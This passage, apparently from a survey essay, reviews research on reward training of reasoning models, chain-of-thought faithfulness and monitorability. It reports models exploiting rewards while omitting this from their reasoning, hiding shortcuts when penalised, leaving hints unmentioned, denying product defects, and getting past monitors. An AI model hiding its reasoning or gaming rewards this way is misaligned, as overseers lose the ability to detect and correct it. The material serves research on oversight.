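Surprisingly, when the scorer trained only on final answers rated individual steps, its ratings matched people's labels 85% of the time but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it to learn than working out the answer. When they used this scorer to choose the solutions for training the answer-only model, the share of right answers that included a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Labels based only on final answers can therefore favour sound steps if a model learns to predict those labels. The researchers warn that this may be peculiar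 to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, a model might get high ratings by manipulating users.

### Grading steps to choose a solution

OpenAI, which favoured step grading partly for safety reasons, tested it on harder problems six months later. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a GPT-4 model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, and three methods of choosing among them were compared. The most common answer was right for 69.6% of the problems. A scorer trained on final answers chose a right answer for 72.4%, and one trained on people's step labels for 78.2%.

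The step-trained scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results, so one doubtful step can greatly lower the score of an otherwise good solution. A solution with ten steps at 98% scores 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two scorers had learned from different solutions. OpenAI had shown its labellers mainly convincing solutions with wrong answers, since those revealed the most about the scorer's mistakes. To correct for this, the researchers used the large step-trained scorer, instead of people, to label identical sets of solutions for smaller scorers. Step labels produced better scorers at every size of training set. They also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

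*Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes the difference from the 2022 result to the amount of labelling. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while OpenAI trained on about 75,000. When OpenAI trained scorers on only a few step labels, they also did about as well as scorers trained on many final answers.

At first, OpenAI's labellers could write a step themselves when all the model's suggestions were bad. After they did, the solution often got stuck in reasonable steps that made little progress, or needed constant help, so OpenAI dropped the option. This is weak evidence that inserting human-written steps into a model's reasoning may not improve it.

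Neither experiment tested the kind of training that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Uesato and colleagues ran only five rounds of training, on solutions a few lines long, and OpenAI didn't use rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI judged the chosen solutions by their final answers, so its percentages don't show how often the steps were sound.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that researchers have since found ways to label steps automatically and to train step graders with formal verification tools instead of people. Using a grader's scores as rewards is riskier than using them to choose among finished solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit the grader's flaws and earn higher scores without reasoning better.

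### How much a final result can teach

A step grade shows where a solution went wrong, so it seems obvious that a model should learn more from step grades than from final results. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions the difference is limited. Their learner sees a collection of complete attempts and the total reward for each. It finds step scores that add up to the totals as closely as possible, then treats those scores as if someone had graded the steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant multiple of

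$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here the error is the gap between a model's true average reward and the average the learned scores predict. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring rules the learner considers. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new model and the model that produced the attempts take the same action in the same situation.

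The difficulty is that a learner might give one step too much credit and the next too little, and still get the total right. This is hard to sustain if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes, because an error made before that point would have to cancel against many different continuations. Jia and colleagues use this to show that outcome data needs at most a polynomial factor more attempts than step data, such as a power of $H$, rather than exponentially more.

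Ordinary text has no such junctions, because the situation is everything the model has written so far. Once two attempts differ, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that $C$ then essentially becomes a ratio for whole attempts. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 30 choices, that ratio is $2^{30}$, or about a billion, so the guarantee is still true but no longer very useful.

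The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. A checker that sees only the final answer doesn't provide that sum. It gives full marks to the lucky attempt at the cookie problem, which adds four and two, and a learner can't tell from those marks, however many it gets, that the first step was wrong.

The same paper proves that if a developer grades each step by how much it changes a model's chance of finishing correctly, maximizing those grades leads to the same best behaviour as maximizing the final reward. Suppose a model solves the cookie problem 40% of the time from the beginning, but 70% of the time once it finds there are 8 dozen cookies. That step earns 0.3. Nobody has to judge the steps, but the grade measures whether a step helps the model reach the answer, which may not be the same as whether the step is true.

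### Right answers after irrelevant steps

Some researchers doubt that the meaning of a trace has much to do with the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) argue that people read human thinking into text such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment", much as they see pictures in a Rorschach inkblot. The researchers accept that writing a trace improves accuracy, but they object to assuming that the text means the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. This assumption is nearly impossible to check in a model like R1, which was trained on data that outsiders can't see and can write dozens of pages of ambiguous prose.

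Researchers trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, a task with steps that a program can check. Before giving the path, the models wrote a log of every square that a standard search method called A* would examine. Some models trained on 500,000 mazes with the correct paths and logs. Others trained on the same mazes and paths, but with each log swapped for one from an unrelated maze.

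On tree-like mazes, the model trained on correct logs found a valid path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on swapped logs and 10.0% for a model trained on paths alone. On grids with randomly placed walls, swapping the logs raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%. The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given.

The researchers then applied GRPO with rewards for correct paths. The model trained on correct logs for grids with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy, but the share of its right answers with a fully valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The equivalent model for tree-like mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its share of valid logs rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%.

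The validity test is strict, since one illegal operation invalidates a log of thousands of tokens. A log with one error may still have guided the model to the path. The high figures for tree-like mazes suggest that models can follow a taught procedure quite reliably on familiar problems. But on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, the share of right answers with valid logs fell to about half.

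Chandra and colleagues found that training on traces full of wrong steps sharply lowered accuracy, which seems to contradict what Valmeekam and colleagues found. But those traces also led to wrong answers, while Valmeekam and colleagues followed every swapped log with the right path. A model can learn to ignore an irrelevant log, and may still benefit from the extra computation of writing more tokens before the answer.

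A program wrote all these logs, so the experiment doesn't directly test human reasoning traces. But it shows that a model can learn to imitate the form of a sound procedure and find right answers without carrying it out. People who train a model on good human reasoning would therefore need separate evidence that the model uses that reasoning to reach its answers.

### Cutting a trace short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, offer two ways to get such evidence. The first, causal importance, measures how much the model's answer changes when someone cuts its trace short. For a trace of $T$ tokens:

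$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to its final answer after the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and $p_T$ is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and has a maximum of about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

One of their test problems is to find $a$ in $91a + 101 = 2103$. The model subtracts 101 to get $91a = 2002$, then divides by 91 to get 22. Suppose it gives 22 a probability of 5% after a quarter of the trace, 5% after half, 60% after three quarters and 95% at the end. The divergences from the final probability are 0.49, 0.49, 0.10 and 0, which average 0.27. If the model had given 22 a probability of 90% from the start, the average would be below 0.005. The trace would look just as good, but the model would have settled on 22 before writing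 the trace.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the trace is complete enough to stand alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't. The equation passes because "$a = 2002/91$" gives the answer by division. On a small sudoku, the trained model wrote only that it would fill in the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and block contained every digit once, which isn't enough to work out the answer without the grid.

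Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time. Causal importance fell on 19 of them, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 puzzles. For Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trained model wrote only that the player needs to find the correct number for each cell.

The model may not have needed to reason on many of these puzzles. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did about 5 points better when trained to answer immediately than when trained to reason. Where either measure had ended high, training with reasoning was better by 18 points. The two measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

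The same pattern held on the most difficult problems in MATH, where outcome-reward training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. So outcome rewards can lead a model to use its steps when it can't find the answer any other way, but they provide no incentive to do so when it can.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. In the paper's example of an improved trace on MATH, the model tries to find the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$. The region is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates its area as half of 6 times 1.5, which is also 4.5. A reader could recover the right answer from this trace even though it describes the wrong shape.

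### Where the better traces came from

For eight of the lowest-scoring puzzles, Yu and colleagues ran a short round of SFT before the reward training, using reasoning traces without the final answers. The table shows approximate averages after the reward training.

| Traces used for SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
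| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This is good evidence for a cold start, and two examples are very few. But the traces came from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, so the result supports imitation before reward and leaves open whether human-written traces would help. The researchers had also asked o3-mini to write so that a verifier could follow the reasoning and reach the same answer, which is close to what the sufficiency score measures.

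Yu and colleagues got the same improvement without any examples by adding either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a right answer. Adding either one raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. To check that the model wasn't just copying the question into its trace, they repeated the sufficiency test with copied passages removed and still found a gain.

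Rewarding a measure can also lead a model to satisfy it in unhelpful ways. In one puzzle, the task is to find the fewest swaps that would make a short string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the causal importance reward, the model filled two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers as large as 992, then answered 557. The answer may well have depended on these lists, even though they were unrelated to the puzzle.

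### Hints that a model doesn't mention

Another way to test faithfulness is to give the model a reason for its answer and see whether the reason appears in the trace. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

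Anthropic's researchers also examined whether outcome-based reinforcement learning makes traces more faithful. Faithfulness improved a little at first, then levelled off. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, as one would expect if the model mostly followed the hints. Changing how the training updates passed through the reasoning trace made the model mention hints more often and follow wrong ones less.

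Rates of acknowledgement aren't always low. In a similar test that Young ran on 12 open reasoning models, they ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. This doesn't show which kind of training is best, because the families differ in many other ways and nearly all the models had some reinforcement learning. The scoring is also uncertain, since three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

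*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace may be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. The hint can change the steps, which can then change the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which leads it to the hinted option. Cutting that trace short might well change the answer, so the trace could score high on causal importance and still fail a test of whether it mentions the hint. A supervisor reading it could find the bad argument that produced the answer, but not the model's reason for making that argument.

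### A model that stopped reasoning

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, published in May 2026, gave an extreme case of a reasoning trace that didn't account for the answer. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas had scored higher on a benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a right prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It could gain another point for format, half for marking a section as its reasoning and half for labelling its answer.

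Without SFT first, the model stopped reasoning partway through training. It kept earning the format reward, which depended only on the markers and not on the text between them. The researchers then added a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters, and the model repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. This model was right on 72.7% of the test pairs. A model that started with SFT on reasoning traces wrote coherent arguments throughout and was right on 71.4%. With 869 test pairs, that difference is too small to matter.

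The traces for that SFT came partly from people. The researchers had a language model search published papers for passages where authors explained why one method had beaten another, and it found usable explanations for 170 training pairs. The authors had written these explanations only after seeing the results. A second set of traces, written by GPT-5, also kept the reasoning coherent, so human explanations don't seem to have been essential.

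Starting with SFT did not always prevent the problem either. When Mule and colleagues used the first set and then a different variant of GRPO, the reasoning shrank as training went on. The model often generated the claim that one idea was better because it was more recent, even when neither description included a date.

The best model on the main test, trained with SFT on the winning labels alone, reached 77.1% without doing any reasoning. On a separate set of 1,750 pairs built by other researchers, the model with the shrinking, superficial explanations came first with 67.5%, while the one with the coherent arguments scored 61.8%.

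## Whether reasoning stays readable as models improve

Mule and colleagues' model stopped writing real arguments on a task it could do without them. Stronger models can skip written steps on harder tasks too, which leaves a supervisor less to read. The text they do write may also drift from ordinary language.

Either change would reduce *monitorability*, which is how well an overseer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, here by reading its chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two components, legibility and coverage. Coverage is how much of the reasoning behind an answer appears in the trace, and even a perfectly legible trace can omit a crucial step.

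The monitor is usually another model. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores the monitoring by multiplying the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of acceptable behaviour it lets pass. A monitor that gets both right 90% of the time scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, because it lets no acceptable behaviour pass.

### Why rewards might change the language

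*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides of the argument. Its co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Before reasoning models, developers pretrained a model on human text and then adjusted it using human ratings, so people had written or judged nearly everything that shaped it. Outcome-reward training relies much less on people, and nothing in the reward encourages the model to stay legible if developers greatly increase the computing power they spend on it. The paper cites earlier experiments in which models trained on outcome rewards drifted away from legible English.

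Such drift can occur even if it doesn't help the model. Under GRPO, a stray word in the only correct attempt out of 16 is reinforced as strongly as the useful working. Over many problems these effects should roughly cancel, but if chance makes the word more common, the accuracy reward won't reverse the change. A KL penalty would, but some developers have dropped it.

A change that does help would spread faster. If the model invents an abbreviation that lets it fit more checking into the token limit, attempts that use the abbreviation will succeed more often, and training will make it more common whether or not anyone else can read it.

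### Why the language might last

Hard problems may force a model to write out some of its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer design, which passes each token through a fixed series of layers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a token the model writes. A capable model can probably solve the cookie problem within its layers, but if a problem needs a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, some of the results have to pass through the trace.

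This shows that the trace must contain information, but not that people can understand it. To argue that they can, Korbak and colleagues point to pretraining, which gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. Private meanings are also hard to acquire gradually. A model that began writing "dozen" to mean ten would also have to read it as ten in later steps, and it would get answers wrong until it did both.

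Models also often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable than a model's need to write out its reasoning on harder tasks, but it has already helped researchers catch misbehaviour. For example, models that exploited a flaw in their reward sometimes wrote "Let's hack" first.

Rewarding only the answer may help here, because it doesn't punish a model for writing that it intends to cheat. Human ratings of visible text could discourage such admissions, since they favour text that looks helpful and harmless. Training on human-annotated traces could have a similar effect, because annotators are unlikely to write down an intention to cheat, and a model that imitates them might learn to leave it out. Supporters of human-written reasoning seldom discuss this possible drawback.

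A model's need to write out its reasoning protects an overseer only when the harmful act requires long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. Even on a hard task, the model might write out only reasoning that looks harmless and omit the part that would reveal the harm.

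### Odd words in released models

There is some evidence that models people use have drifted away from readable writing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages, and Kirchner and colleagues' model wrote largely unintelligible solutions late in its training. A commenter on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quoted OpenAI's reasoning model o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubted that this was an efficient code, because such a code would hardly repeat a word. They thought o3 had drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

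Another explanation is that the extra words give the model more computation before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models, for example, found valid paths after writing logs that had nothing to do with the maze. Deleting the odd phrases and checking whether o3's answers change would help distinguish the two explanations, but only OpenAI can easily run that test.

*Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that GPT-5 has also produced gibberish in its reasoning, but judges that models still mostly reason in ways people can understand. These examples show that strange text occurs in reward-trained models, but not how common it is. They also don't show whether rewards caused it, because outsiders can't compare the same model before and after reward training.

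However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that outcome-reward training can make reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect. This fits Wen and colleagues' argument that rewards for correct answers favour sound steps. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* says earlier research is inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability.

### Better base models need to write less

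A readable chain of thought is of limited use if the model does its important reasoning elsewhere. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without a chain of thought, and controlling what the chain of thought contains, which OpenAI calls controllability.

Models reasoned better without writing when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning that the base models predicted text better. Some architecture changes had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly predicts how well the finished model reasons without writing. This relationship makes sense, because a base model has to work out some of a proof to predict its next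 word. The correlation could also partly reflect other differences between older and newer models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the student's time, not the model's.

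*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result on a wider set of tasks. It estimated that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly every task in the test set. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

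Architecture may explain part of the jump. draganover cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing the next token. If the report is right, Astra can carry out a much longer chain of steps between tokens. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new architectures could weaken the need for models to write out their reasoning.

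OpenAI's own tests found a loss of monitorability, as one would expect from these results. The technology news site The Stack reported in September 2026 that Astra's model card described a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of the model's misbehaviour. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, said he was deeply worried because the company's safety strategy had no good substitute for reading the chain of thought.

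Neither better pretraining nor a looped architecture depends on how developers later teach the model to reason. If a developer trained a base model like Astra's using only SFT on human-written traces, the model could presumably still solve many problems without writing out its reasoning. Its traces might look thoroughly human, but on those problems it could omit them or write something else and still get the answer right.

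### Control over what the trace shows

Outcome rewards are more relevant to the second ability, control over the trace, but the evidence on their effect conflicts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The leading models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

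Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning traces, but control fell when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning. In one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with rewards on mathematics, the control score dropped by more than a factor of ten. In November, however, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can also increase control, as can training on model-generated data, which weakens the earlier evidence that outcome rewards protect against it.

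Both results could be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The OLMo model's training rewarded right answers in mathematics and did not reward following instructions about its style of reasoning. A model that is also rewarded for following instructions in its replies might start following them in its reasoning as well. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues presented the March study on a discussion forum in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, and one of them offered a related guess there about Anthropic's models. He suggested that newer Claude models have less control than older ones because they had more outcome-reward training, and because Anthropic may have trained some older models on how their reasoning looked. Outsiders can't check either part of this guess.

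The finding on model-generated data should concern developers who hope to keep reasoning readable through imitation, because most of the traces they now use for SFT come from models. The finding does not show whether human-written traces would have the same effect.

A model's control over its reasoning trace can help the reader. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, for example, wanted their Greek models to switch to English reasoning on request, which requires some of this control. But the same ability might also let a model follow a request to leave something out of its trace.

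In tests in December 2026, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The newer models still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网 reported, which agrees with OpenAI's result on longer reasoning. The tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

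AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced model review both the actions and the reasoning of another. In one set of tests with a monitor that saw only actions, newer models went undetected more often than older ones, so oversight was getting harder even apart from any change in the reasoning traces. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

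### Why penalties make it worse

A developer who finds bad reasoning in a trace may want to penalise it. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. It can solve the task honestly, which works 30% of the time, or take a shortcut by writing a program that recognises those particular tests, which always works. If the developer takes away a point whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut, the model averages 0.3 points for honest attempts, 0 for shortcuts it mentions and 1 for shortcuts it doesn't mention. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

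In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers rewarded models partly on a monitor's judgement of their reasoning. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, but too much led them to hide their intentions while still often cheating. The researchers concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the improvement from such training to keep the reasoning informative.

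*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the same risk. In that case, a developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned in its reasoning would overestimate how much the model had improved.

Training can make a model's reasoning less honest even when the reasoning is left out of the reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a penalty on final outputs alone can do this in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because each token depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. DeepSeek-AI's precaution of scoring only R1's final summary for helpfulness would therefore have reduced the pressure on its reasoning without eliminating it. In tests, the paper's two remedies, one for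 each effect, improved the balance between monitorability and performance.

Pressure on the trace may do less harm when it doesn't conflict with the main reward. For example, a model can usually earn DeepSeek-AI's reward for keeping to one language by writing the same reasoning in English, whereas the model in the programming example can avoid the penalty only by giving up the shortcut or hiding it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI nevertheless avoids applying direct pressure to the reasoning of its leading models, because even training for readability or a consistent style could make the text a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

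Korbak and colleagues allow exceptions to this rule. They argue that process supervision might lead a model to reason in safer ways, and that a developer could reasonably accept slightly worse monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. A cold start on readable traces avoids some of the difficulty, since it sets the model's habits before the rewards begin and never penalises the model for a particular admission, but the later rewards could still change those habits.

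### Rewarding traces for being informative

Developers might instead reward a trace for revealing what the model is about to do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that ordinary training shapes a trace to help produce the answer, so the trace may not keep the information a monitor needs. They therefore trained models to keep it.

Their reward measures how much a trace helps to predict the model's own output. For each problem, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by an output. Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after trace $k$. The reward for trace $i$ is:

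$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of output $i$. The fraction compares the probability of the output after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces for the same problem. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task and gives one program a probability of 0.5 after its own trace but 0.01 after each of the other three traces. The average is 0.1325, so before the division by length the reward is 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.39. If every trace contained only a promise to write code that passes the tests, the program would be about equally likely after each of them, and the reward would be near zero.

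A shortcut that the model leaves out of its trace therefore tends to score badly, because the trace doesn't help to predict the program. A penalty on bad-looking reasoning creates the opposite incentive, since it encourages the model to leave the shortcut out. The method also doesn't need labels for bad behaviour or a monitor's judgement, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one particular monitor.

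A trace could be informative but unreadable if the model invented a private code that perfectly predicted its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, as it would by giving old words new meanings. They also limit the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

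### What the tests covered

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on three models with reasoning that earlier training had made less informative. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that cheated on programming tests and rarely revealed it in its reasoning. They used hidden tests to identify the cheating.

| Further training | Cheated | Solved the task properly | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
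|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative traces, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| The same reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. Rewarding length alone made the traces about as long but hardly helped the monitor.

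The second model, gpt-oss-120b, had learned from artificial documents to deny product defects to customers and to keep this out of its reasoning. It denied defects in 55.6% of relevant conversations before the new training and 24.5% after. The monitor caught 39.5% of those denials before the training and 93.1% after.

For the third test, the researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to shorten its reasoning on science questions. An AI judge scored the traces from 0 to 4 on coverage and legibility, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after this training. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 24% on AIME problems, where simply rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well.

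The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model that hadn't had such damage. One monitor used partial traces to predict whether the model's replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The traces also became shorter. Another measure was how often some part of a trace noticeably changed the probability of the answer, and gains there were small compared with the uncertainty.

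A model might earn this reward just by copying its answer into its reasoning. The researchers removed the copies they could detect, and the improvement remained. On the programming tasks, they also found that the trained model's reasoning more often described what its program did. The original model had often described a general solution and then written code for the specific tests.

Earlier in the year, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had shown that monitoring can work only if a trace carries information about the output and the monitor can extract it. A related reward can go wrong, as when Yu and colleagues' reward for causal importance led a model to write lists of apparently arbitrary numbers. AI systems rather than people judged legibility in the new tests. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of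 Reasoning Models* argues for testing traces on weaker models as well, since monitoring often depends on such models.

Anwar and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive further training, such as another long round of outcome rewards. They also didn't test models that adapt to avoid monitoring, or agents that work through many steps. None of their models could reason without writing nearly as well as Astra can. They cite Google's Gemini 4 Argon as a model that generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. The reward would have to make openness a lasting habit in such a model, because the model could do the work without disclosing its reasoning.

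## Whether behaviour becomes more or less predictable

A supervisor who can't rely on a model's written reasoning has to judge the model by what it does. The company Conjecture expected systems that think like people to fail like people. Researchers can test part of this expectation by giving models and people the same tasks and comparing their mistakes.

A model can be predictable without behaving like a person. A program that always picks the option with the highest average payoff is unlike most people, but anyone who can do the arithmetic can predict its choices. Human-like behaviour mainly makes a model easier to predict for someone who knows people well but knows little about the model.

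### How far models are from people

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and three general-purpose models. On 13 of the tasks, the models scored about as well as the people. Given only the scores on those tasks, a statistical classifier barely distinguished models from people, reaching 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given information about how each participant did the tasks, it reached 0.88.

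In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, a player draws repeatedly from four decks of cards, two of them riskier than the others. The score is the money won. Features of the player's behaviour include how often they return to the same deck and whether they leave it after a loss. The researchers measured the distance between a model and people on each feature with a statistic called Cohen's d:

$$|d| = \frac{|\text{model's average} - \text{people's average}|}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

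Suppose people pick the same deck again 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model that does so 30% of the time is then at a distance of 1.

The researchers also trained five open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks that can be presented as plain text. They used two kinds of SFT. One trained the model to reproduce each choice a person had made. The other also penalised the model when its behaviour over a whole simulated session differed from people's average on the chosen features. The table also includes Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on more than 10 million human choices.

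| Model | Distance from people | Sessions classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before this training | 0.86 | 7% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Five models trained on human choices (average) | 0.40 | 42% |
| Five models trained on choices and features (average) | 0.22 | 66% |

Imitating people clearly made the models behave more like people on the tasks they were trained on. The figure of 0.22 makes the second method look better than it is, because its training directly reduced the difference that the test measures. On features left out of training, the two methods were almost equal, with average distances of 0.36 and 0.38.

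The effect was weaker still when models were tested on a different task from the one they were trained on. For example, models trained to gamble like people were tested on sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Across such tests, the average distance was 0.62 after training on choices and 0.66 after adding the features. The classifier labelled only 17% and 20% of the sessions as human, respectively, compared with 11% for the same models before training.

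These results don't show that outcome rewards make models less human-like, because Rmus and colleagues didn't train a model with outcome rewards. The distances also varied widely between tasks. Claude's average distance from people, 1.65, came mostly from the gambling task, where its distance was 3.32. On card sorting, its distance was 0.48, smaller than Centaur's.

A broader comparison suggests that models are slowly becoming more like people in their everyday judgements. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 258 psychological experiments, many of which asked questions with no right answer, such as how to divide blame for a bad outcome. Newer and larger models matched people's average answers better. On text experiments, the best squared correlation with those averages was 0.59, compared with 0.93 for the consistency of the human answers themselves. Models had improved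 much faster in mathematics and programming.

When Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers varied little. Its next answer to that question is therefore easy to predict, but the model is a poor stand-in for a varied group of people.

### A reward for matching people

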